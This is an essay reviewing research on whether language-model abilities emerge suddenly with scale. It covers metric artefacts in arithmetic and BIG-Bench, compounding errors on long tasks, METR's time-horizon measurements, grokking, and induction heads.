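The 0.05 percent error reported in the paper's abstract is the smallest of four. A single curve fitted to the whole of HumanEval was off by 9 percent in the first series. The forecasts also extended only 1.6 times beyond the largest model used to make them, a much shorter step than developers usually take between generations. Still, these were real predictions, and the last two concern success rates so low that a model would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

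This matters for the argument that present failure implies a future limit, which assumes that larger systems have failed by as much as smaller ones. For Emoji Movie, a conventional score would have supported that assumption, but PassUntil shows it to be false. Larger systems were already doing better, as the sceptic would have expected if scale were going to help.

Some tasks did not follow the formula even at this resolution. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks with unnatural patterns, which a model has to work out from solved examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the formula as the models grew. The researchers call this "accelerated emergence" and regard it as hard to predict. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit on attempts, so the curves were incomplete. Each task had only 20 questions, so the exact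 shapes of the curves are uncertain.

Hu and colleagues proved that if the success rate on each reasoning step follows the formula, the success rate on the whole task follows it or grows more slowly, because the hardest step limits it. The need to get several steps right, which was the obvious explanation for faster growth, therefore doesn't account for it. They suggest that a model contains more than one mechanism for the task, and that a mechanism which improves faster with scale eventually takes over. A curve with two such mechanisms fitted better, though it also had more adjustable numbers, and they describe their test of this idea as superficial.

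PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice questions because random guessing soon produces a right answer, and the noise from guessing hides the small improvements the method is meant to detect.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic because it had supplied the best-known jumps and anyone could query OpenAI's GPT-3 models. These were available with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Exact-match accuracy showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same answers by token edit distance, the curves rose steadily. With more test questions, they found that every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically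 as answers got longer, as p^L implies.

The last result is the most persuasive, because it confirms a specific numerical prediction. The smoothness is harder to judge, because the two largest models differ 26-fold in size and almost any rising curve looks smooth when it has only four points. Berti and colleagues add that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, on which a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up as much room as one from 0.1 to 1 percent. They object that a rise from 10 to 100 percent is still a jump, and that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed the results matched their formula without testing the match statistically.

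The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. Jumps that came from the models should appear under every reasonable score, while jumps that came from the scoring should cluster under a few. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the breakthroughness of every combination of task, score and model family. BIG-Bench tasks used 39 different main scores, and at most five of these ever showed a possible jump. Berti and colleagues consider the threshold for a possible jump too high. They say a case counted only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100, so a model family scoring 5, 5, 6 and 90 percent, with a breakthroughness of 85, would not have qualified.

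High breakthroughness only suggests a sudden gain, so Schaeffer and colleagues also surveyed cases that Wei had identified by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases were measured with one of two scores, exact match or the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade.

That percentage means less if the two scores are very common. If 92 percent of all BIG-Bench results used them, 92 percent of the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, and that the other scores showed no jumps, which partly answers this concern. They also warn about searching so many combinations of task, score and model family. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, there are close to 90,000 combinations, and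 a few will show jumps by luck.

As part of the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues also regraded tasks on which the performance of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade. When they used the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, dispute what this result means. On a multiple-choice question, the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, and a lower score is better. Suppose a test has four options, each of which is right equally often. Without using the question at all, a model can score 1.5 by always putting all its probability on the first option, or 0.75 by always giving each option 25 percent. A smooth improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has become less overconfident. Du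 and colleagues calculate that only the largest LaMDA model did better on the four tasks than it would have by giving every option equal probability. That calculation depends on their inference about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores, but the general point about the Brier score does not.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then scored the same networks by the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set of up to five correctly. These experiments prove that a scoring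 rule can produce a jump, but they can't show how often that happened in language models.

### When only the right answer counts

Wei, replying on his blog, agrees that some jumps become smooth under a score that gives partial credit, but argues that they still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and in his view any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

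Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about token edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 gets one digit wrong and is off by 7,000, yet it loses no more credit than a model that gets only the last digit wrong.

Wei's reply is right about usefulness. If a company can use a system only when its answers are wholly correct, the system became useful when its exact-match score rose, even if the underlying improvement was smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this, noting that human preferences may have thresholds. The reply also matters for predictions of AI's limits. The prediction that language models will never add reliably is about whole answers, so a rise in exact match refutes it, however gradually the token probabilities improved. But neither point affects the claim that scoring caused the jump, which Wei concedes for some tasks.

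### Jumps that remain under a continuous score

In 2022, Wei and colleagues anticipated the argument about partial credit and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", because performance on classification tasks jumped too. Choosing among options doesn't require a long answer, so p^L can't fully explain the jumps. But this doesn't refute the broader argument that the choice of score can make steady improvement look sudden, because multiple-choice grading also has a threshold.

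A better objection is that a steady improvement in the loss on right answers may reveal little about whether a model can tell right from wrong. Wei and colleagues had seen this loss improve before the task scores did. But on three classification tasks, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers moved together until a certain scale, when they separated and accuracy rose. Du and colleagues draw the same lesson from *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, where the right and wrong options also separated late.

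Du and colleagues tested this on models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, measuring them repeatedly during training. They used MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, and scored each test by accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. On all three measures, the models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and improved after that. The three sizes followed the same curve when plotted against loss. Losses depend on the training text and the vocabulary, so the 2.2 figure isn't comparable with the values for Chinchilla.

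This is good evidence against the claim that a continuous score always removes a sudden gain. Even on the continuous score, performance stayed flat and then abruptly began to climb, though the climb itself was gradual. Extrapolation would still fail to predict the climb, because the flat stretch before it shows no sign of it.

Tasks in which the model writes out an answer gave more mixed results. Wei and colleagues rescored three of them with measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words or phrases an answer shares with a reference text, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues answer this convincingly with simulations showing that BLEU and ROUGE themselves change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly. Wei and colleagues also point to evidence that is harder to explain away, a large kink in the loss on one of the tasks (converting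 text from the International Phonetic Alphabet) at the scale where the score jumped.

Later studies have found more cases where sharp differences in performance remain under continuous scores. Gu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, trained models on a large body of web text mixed with invented biographies. How much the models learned about the people changed abruptly, both as models grew and as the share of biographies rose, and these changes appeared in the loss on held-out text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the probability of the correct token also rises sharply, over training time and across model sizes. When Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points, the copies still split into good and bad groups under a continuous score.

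The token-probability result calls for some caution, because a continuous score can still make steady improvement look sudden. If the loss on a token falls in equal steps from 8 to 6, 4, 2 and 0, its probability goes from 0.03 percent to 0.2, 1.8, 13.5 and 100 percent. That looks like a sudden gain, although a plot of the loss would be a straight line. Every score stretches some parts of the range more than others. The results from Du and colleagues don't have this weakness, because the probability of the right option stayed at the level of guessing.

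However, Berti and colleagues also report that Sun and Wang analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition with model size on any of the twelve benchmarks, even though most were scored by ordinary accuracy. This suggests that the sudden jumps seen in a few famous model families are not typical. But the leaderboard mixes models with very different training data, and if each family improves suddenly at a different size, the average across families will still rise gradually.

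So the modest claim in Schaeffer and colleagues' text is well supported. The choice of score explains much of the jump in arithmetic, and probably a good many of the BIG-Bench cases. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim many readers may take from the title, that sudden gains with scale are only artefacts.

### Smooth afterwards, but predictable beforehand?

Schaeffer and colleagues often describe the curves under scores that give partial credit as "smooth, continuous, predictable". But a curve can be smooth without being predictable, and they plotted theirs when the largest models already existed, so they did not have to predict where the next point would fall.

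Wei makes this objection. He accepts that a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to forecast exact match, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His own team had measured loss but could not predict from it when the scores would rise. He notes that developers could forecast GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, but could not predict other behaviour even from models with half its compute.

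The formula for exact match shows why the last step is difficult. Suppose a researcher correctly predicts that larger models will get each token right 93 to 97 percent of the time. For an answer of 30 tokens, exact match could then be anywhere from 11 to 40 percent. A small error in the smooth score becomes a large one in the score people care about, and longer answers make this worse.

Hu and colleagues answered part of Wei's challenge within the year, for small models and tasks that nobody can pass by guessing. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that forecasting results on multiple-choice tests also requires the probabilities of the wrong options. For exact answers and working code, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025)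 notes that it isn't obvious which smooth score to use. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes extrapolating task performance as a challenge, even with carefully constructed scores.

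## Long tasks and compounding errors

To score an exact match on a 30-token answer, a model must get every token right, so its chance of success is the chances for each token multiplied together. Fixing a program or running an experiment can take hundreds of steps, and errors compound there because of the task itself, not just the grading, since one bad step can ruin the result. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued from this that language models cannot produce long outputs reliably. Other researchers have since used the same formula to argue that small improvements in these models matter far more than they seem to.

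### One formula, two conclusions

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it continues. Suppose every token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, with no way back. A run of n tokens then stays on course with probability

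P(n) = (1 − e)^n

which is the p^L of exact match again. If e is 1 percent, a run of 100 tokens succeeds 37 percent of the time and a run of 1,000 tokens 0.004 percent of the time. However small e is, a long enough output will almost certainly fail.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the same equation for length. If each step succeeds with probability p, the length of task that a model completes at success rate s is

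H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | under 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, making them ten times rarer lengthens the task a model can complete about tenfold. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would look like a small final gain, from 99 to 99.9 percent. To keep doubling the length, accuracy needs to rise only from 99 percent to 99.5, 99.75 and 99.875. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that shrinking gains on short tests are compatible with exponential growth in the length of task a model can do. On a fixed task of 500 steps, raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent would raise the success rate from 0.7 to 61 percent, a jump like those seen when long answers are scored by exact match.

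The disagreement is about e, so the algebra can't resolve it. LeCun's conclusion requires e to stop falling at some point. If e could never go below 0.1 percent, no amount of scale would take a model past 693 steps at 50 percent success. The formula doesn't imply such a floor. The scaling laws for loss do include a floor, but it doesn't imply one for e, because a model can add to its loss without making a mistake, as when it writes "jazz" where someone else wrote "chocolate".

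### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure reliability separately from knowledge and planning, so they gave the models everything they needed to know. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. In the first experiments, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

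All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model, the largest Qwen3, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy averaged about 95.5 percent per turn. With a constant 99 percent, a model would take 69 turns to make an error in half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for clearly more turns than smaller ones, although first-turn accuracy differed little. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family, but they saw no sign of diminishing returns.

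Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but the loss was smaller in larger models and almost disappeared in those with over 200 billion parameters. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, even in larger models. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They tentatively suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue an error-filled text with more errors, and that larger models are better at continuing text plausibly.

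So LeCun's formula overestimated how well these models would do, because it assumes a constant error rate. But the problem went away in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to continue a pattern they were given. Deleting the history also helped the non-reasoning models, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

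Reasoning also made a large difference when models received all the words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, managed at most six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were constant and independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. The improvement from V3 to R1 came from a change in training, so someone who had studied only the effect of model size would have missed it.

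The task is artificial, and doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. But it bears on one predicted limit of AI. Shojaee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning models give only an "illusion of thinking" because they fail once a task gets long enough. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models in that study followed the correct plan for many steps before they failed, so the results don't show an inability to reason. A model can understand a procedure and still be too unreliable to finish it, and its reliability can improve gradually.

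### What correction does to the formula

The formula also assumes that no error is repaired. Suppose a model gets 99 percent of steps right on the first try and fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm. Its effective error rate is then 0.1 percent, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693, with no improvement in its first-try accuracy.

Dividing up the work has a similar effect. A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step completes 690 steps in a row without an error about 0.1 percent of the time. Suppose the task is instead split into ten blocks of 69 steps, with a test after each block and up to five attempts at each. A single attempt at a block succeeds half the time, five attempts nearly always include a success, and the whole task succeeds 73 percent of the time for about twice the work. This assumes the test always catches a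 bad block. Programmers often have a test close to that, since faulty code tends to crash or fail its tests, but someone choosing a research direction may not learn for months that the choice was poor.

It also assumes that the task can be divided cleanly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thinks that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Debugging one failing test is hard to split up, but a month of software work usually consists of parts that different people could build. If this were always true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that they don't need that understanding might itself take two months.

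### Measuring tasks in human time

Nobody can count the steps in a typical programming task, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. It hires professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Each AI agent gets six tries at every task. METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time t. One way to write it is

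P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50 percent time horizon, the length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It is not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed this to better reasoning, tool use and reliability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time for the whole period barely changed, at 196 days, but it was shorter when measured from 2023 (131 days, interval 107 to 161) and from 2024 (89 days). The first five rows below come from that release, which predates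 a statistical correction METR made in March. The last row is the estimate Cotra gives.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
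| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The data don't fit a constant error rate very well. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about a fifth. Part of the reason is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Compounding errors might explain the mixed results, but GPT-5 probably failed the tasks it never solved because it lacked something specific that those tasks required.

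Equal multiples of the horizon are not equal improvements either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon passed through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent speed-up since 2023 may come from the choice of scale, much like the metric artefacts in arithmetic. The later rise from one hour to about twelve happened above this range, so it can't be explained the same way.

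METR doesn't fit its data with a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth. Small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where progress will stop. The trend therefore gives no evidence of a nearby limit, though it couldn't rule out a distant one.

### Why the estimates get noisy at the top

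The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the test had too few tasks that were hard for the model. METR needs many tasks that the model fails in order to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent. Cotra counts only 19 software tasks in the set that were estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

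As a simplified example, suppose the longest tasks all take eight hours and β is set so that the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. A model that solves half of these tasks then has a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours. That horizon rises to 21 hours for a model that solves 70 percent of them, 40 hours at 80 percent, and over 100 hours at 90 percent. With 19 tasks, a score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. METR's fit also uses shorter tasks, which makes the estimate somewhat more stable, but those tasks provide little information about a model that solves nearly all of them.

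The human times are also uncertain. In the January release, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide the horizons themselves by 2.3. The pace of improvement is therefore better established than any single horizon, unless METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for.

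In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* warned that the task set might not measure well beyond about eight hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evaluations in November. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that calls for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful.

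### Benchmark horizons and real work

Company records can show how well agents perform outside benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents speed up the company's AI research and found that the agents' performance remains uneven.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. METR had no direct measurements for the newest systems, so Naam used horizons extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 percent success, these horizons were 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents achieved in real work with the same models, and 41 times longer than Google's figures. One estimate for the best models at the start of September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks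 of about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to selection bias, because benchmark designers need tasks that a machine can grade, and real work is messier. He adds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. METR gives the same warning. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, its human times are for people new to the project, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues had also found that agents performed much worse on messier tasks. But the exact ratios deserve less trust, because the 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation into the range where METR considers even its direct measurements unreliable.

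The choice of 80 percent also matters. Naam considers the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. Suppose nobody could do 15 percent of the jobs researchers hand over as described, and the agents do as well on the rest as they would on a benchmark. They then need to complete 94 percent of the feasible jobs to reach 80 percent overall. On a curve with the same β as before, that cuts the 80 percent horizon to a fifth of its benchmark value, while the 50 percent horizon falls by only a third. If 20 percent of the jobs were impossible, there would be no 80 percent horizon at all, however capable the agents became. Impossible tasks alone wouldn't produce a 33-fold gap unless their share were close to 20 percent, so messiness probably accounts for some of it.

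A shorter horizon can still grow just as fast. METR found similar exponential trends in domains outside its main task set, although the horizons differed. Naam's evidence of slower growth in real work is more direct, but it comes from one company and covers only June to October.

The size of the gap matters a great deal when predicting a particular year. If real-world horizons doubled every 131 days, METR's rate since 2023, a 33-fold gap would close in about 22 months. If progress is as slow as Naam believes, it would take much longer. Anyone who predicts that agents will never do long real-world tasks needs a reason why their errors should stop becoming rarer or easier to catch. This is most plausible in jobs where nobody can quickly tell a good step from a bad one. Errors there go uncorrected, as in LeCun's formula, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply because it requires a way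 to score the attempts.

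## Sudden learning inside training, and chance between training runs

Scoring rules and compounding steps can both make steady improvement look sudden, but some sudden gains happen because the network changes how it computes its answers. Researchers usually detect this change by testing a single network many times as it trains. They have mostly studied small networks, which they can train with little compute and then analyze in detail, so applying the results to the largest language models requires further argument.

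### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, to fill the gaps in arithmetic tables. One table covered division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do after 12. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to discover the numbers' properties from the table. The network had about 400,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on half of the table's 9,312 entries and tested it on the other half.

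Within 1,000 training steps, the network got nearly all the training entries right. It improved very little on the unseen entries until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect on them. Anyone who had stopped training at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

The scoring rule didn't cause this. The loss on unseen entries got worse between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it fell, so a continuous score would have looked even less promising than accuracy did. But the usual logarithmic axis exaggerates the effect. On a linear axis, the flat stretch takes up only about the first tenth of this run.

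The length of the wait depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, once the training set had shrunk to 25 to 30 percent of the table, each further 1 percent removed lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, removing 5 percent would make the wait five to eight times as long. With large training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalised within the allotted steps, even with 95 percent of the table. That result does not show whether a longer run would have worked.

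Researchers can also cause or prevent grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they did this by controlling the initial size of the parameters. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression. The long delay therefore largely results from the training conditions, and there is no reason to expect a similar delay whenever a network learns something difficult.

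The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls grokking relevant to language models because developers are running out of high-quality text, and extra training on the same data might bring a shift "from memorization to understanding". The arithmetic experiments give little support for this hope. With the team's usual 512 examples per step, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the division data, whereas pretraining repeats little of its text. The networks also needed a sizeable share of all possible entries, and no collection of text contains that much of all possible sentences.

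Better evidence comes from pretraining itself. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues used pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". They counted a pair as seen if the phrase that carries the contrast had occurred in a given stretch of the training text, and as unseen otherwise. On all five grammatical phenomena examined, models generalised to the unseen pairs only after a delay. So something like grokking happens in ordinary pretraining, although the delayed generalisation was not necessarily sudden.

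### What changes while the score stays flat

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when it grokked. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network treats each number as a rotation. To add a and b it combines the two rotations using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and it then scores each candidate answer c by

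cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is largest when c is the right answer. It does this at five speeds of rotation, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. One speed would not be enough. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. If all five speeds count equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers deleted these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they deleted everything else. They then measured how much of the mechanism was already present earlier in training, using two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before the visible gain and help to explain it. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed, so it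 rises as the network comes to depend on the rotations.

| Phase | Epochs (passes through the data) | Loss on unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

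The network had built the mechanism well before its test score improved. The cause seems to be weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all the parameters throughout training. Rotation needs smaller parameters than memorisation, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it and finally removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that Varma and colleagues also used this picture of two competing mechanisms to correctly predict new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on less data.

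Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply to one small task, took a lot of manual work, and don't predict when the jump will come. They could define the measures only because they already had a network that had finished learning, and a developer whose model still fails at a task has no such network.

Grokking involves memorisation, but plateaus also occur when every training example is new. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of 1s at k particular positions is even or odd. The network isn't told which positions count. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that has found two of the right positions and one wrong one still does no better than chance, so its accuracy doesn't show that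 it is getting closer.

Many kinds of network solved small versions of the puzzle, usually after the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped rapidly. The timing suggests that they progressed steadily during the flat stretch rather than searching at random until they got lucky. Random search sometimes succeeds at once, but in a million trials no run finished much earlier than usual. Training time also depended mainly on the starting parameters and hardly at all on which examples came up. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically why some of these networks progress steadily. The first adjustments to the parameters are slightly different at the relevant positions, and training keeps amplifying the difference. For an idealised network, they proved that the error rate stays at or above 49 percent for almost all the time before success.

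Sparse parity also supports the sceptic in one respect. In theory, training by small adjustments needs a number of steps that grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k. With 10 relevant positions out of 50, there are about 10 billion possible combinations, so the flat stretch could outlast any practical training run. Yet a standard method for solving systems of equations finds the positions quickly if the data contain no errors, so a claim that computers will never solve the task would be wrong even if it were nearly true of this training method.

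Hidden progress could be a by-product of learning rather than the cause of the jump. Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* by interfering with training. They mainly trained transformers to read 16 numbers and write the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. This requires attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier tokens to use. Between about steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the right numbers was already rising. When the researchers multiplied that attention by ten, the plateau got shorter, and when they cut it to a half or a fifth, the plateau got longer. Networks that started with fully trained attention had no plateau, while starting with other fully trained parts didn't help. So in these networks, slow learning of attention causes the plateau.

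Gopalani and Hu also looked at real language models, but only for two symptoms of the plateau: repetitive output and nearly identical internal states for different tokens. Both appeared very early in pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity between internal states fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. This shows that large models start out in a similar condition, but a much later jump in, say, arithmetic may have a different cause.

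*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) provides weaker evidence. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and found a point where its output changed from fragments to real words, though the loss curve showed nothing unusual. But one of their measures, the number of correctly spelled words, works like exact match, so gradual improvement on single letters could produce much of that change.

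### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The clearest phase change in actual language models involves induction heads. An attention head is one of the many units that carry out attention, and an induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, the head finds what followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely. This works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training. The mechanism needs two heads in successive layers, because the first has to record which token came before each token.

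Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump, even though it averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would leave no visible trace on it.

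The change made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted another "Dursley".

Timing alone can't show that induction heads caused the improvement, since something else might have caused both. So Olsson and colleagues ran two further tests. One-layer transformers normally can't form induction heads, and their in-context learning stays poor. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning.

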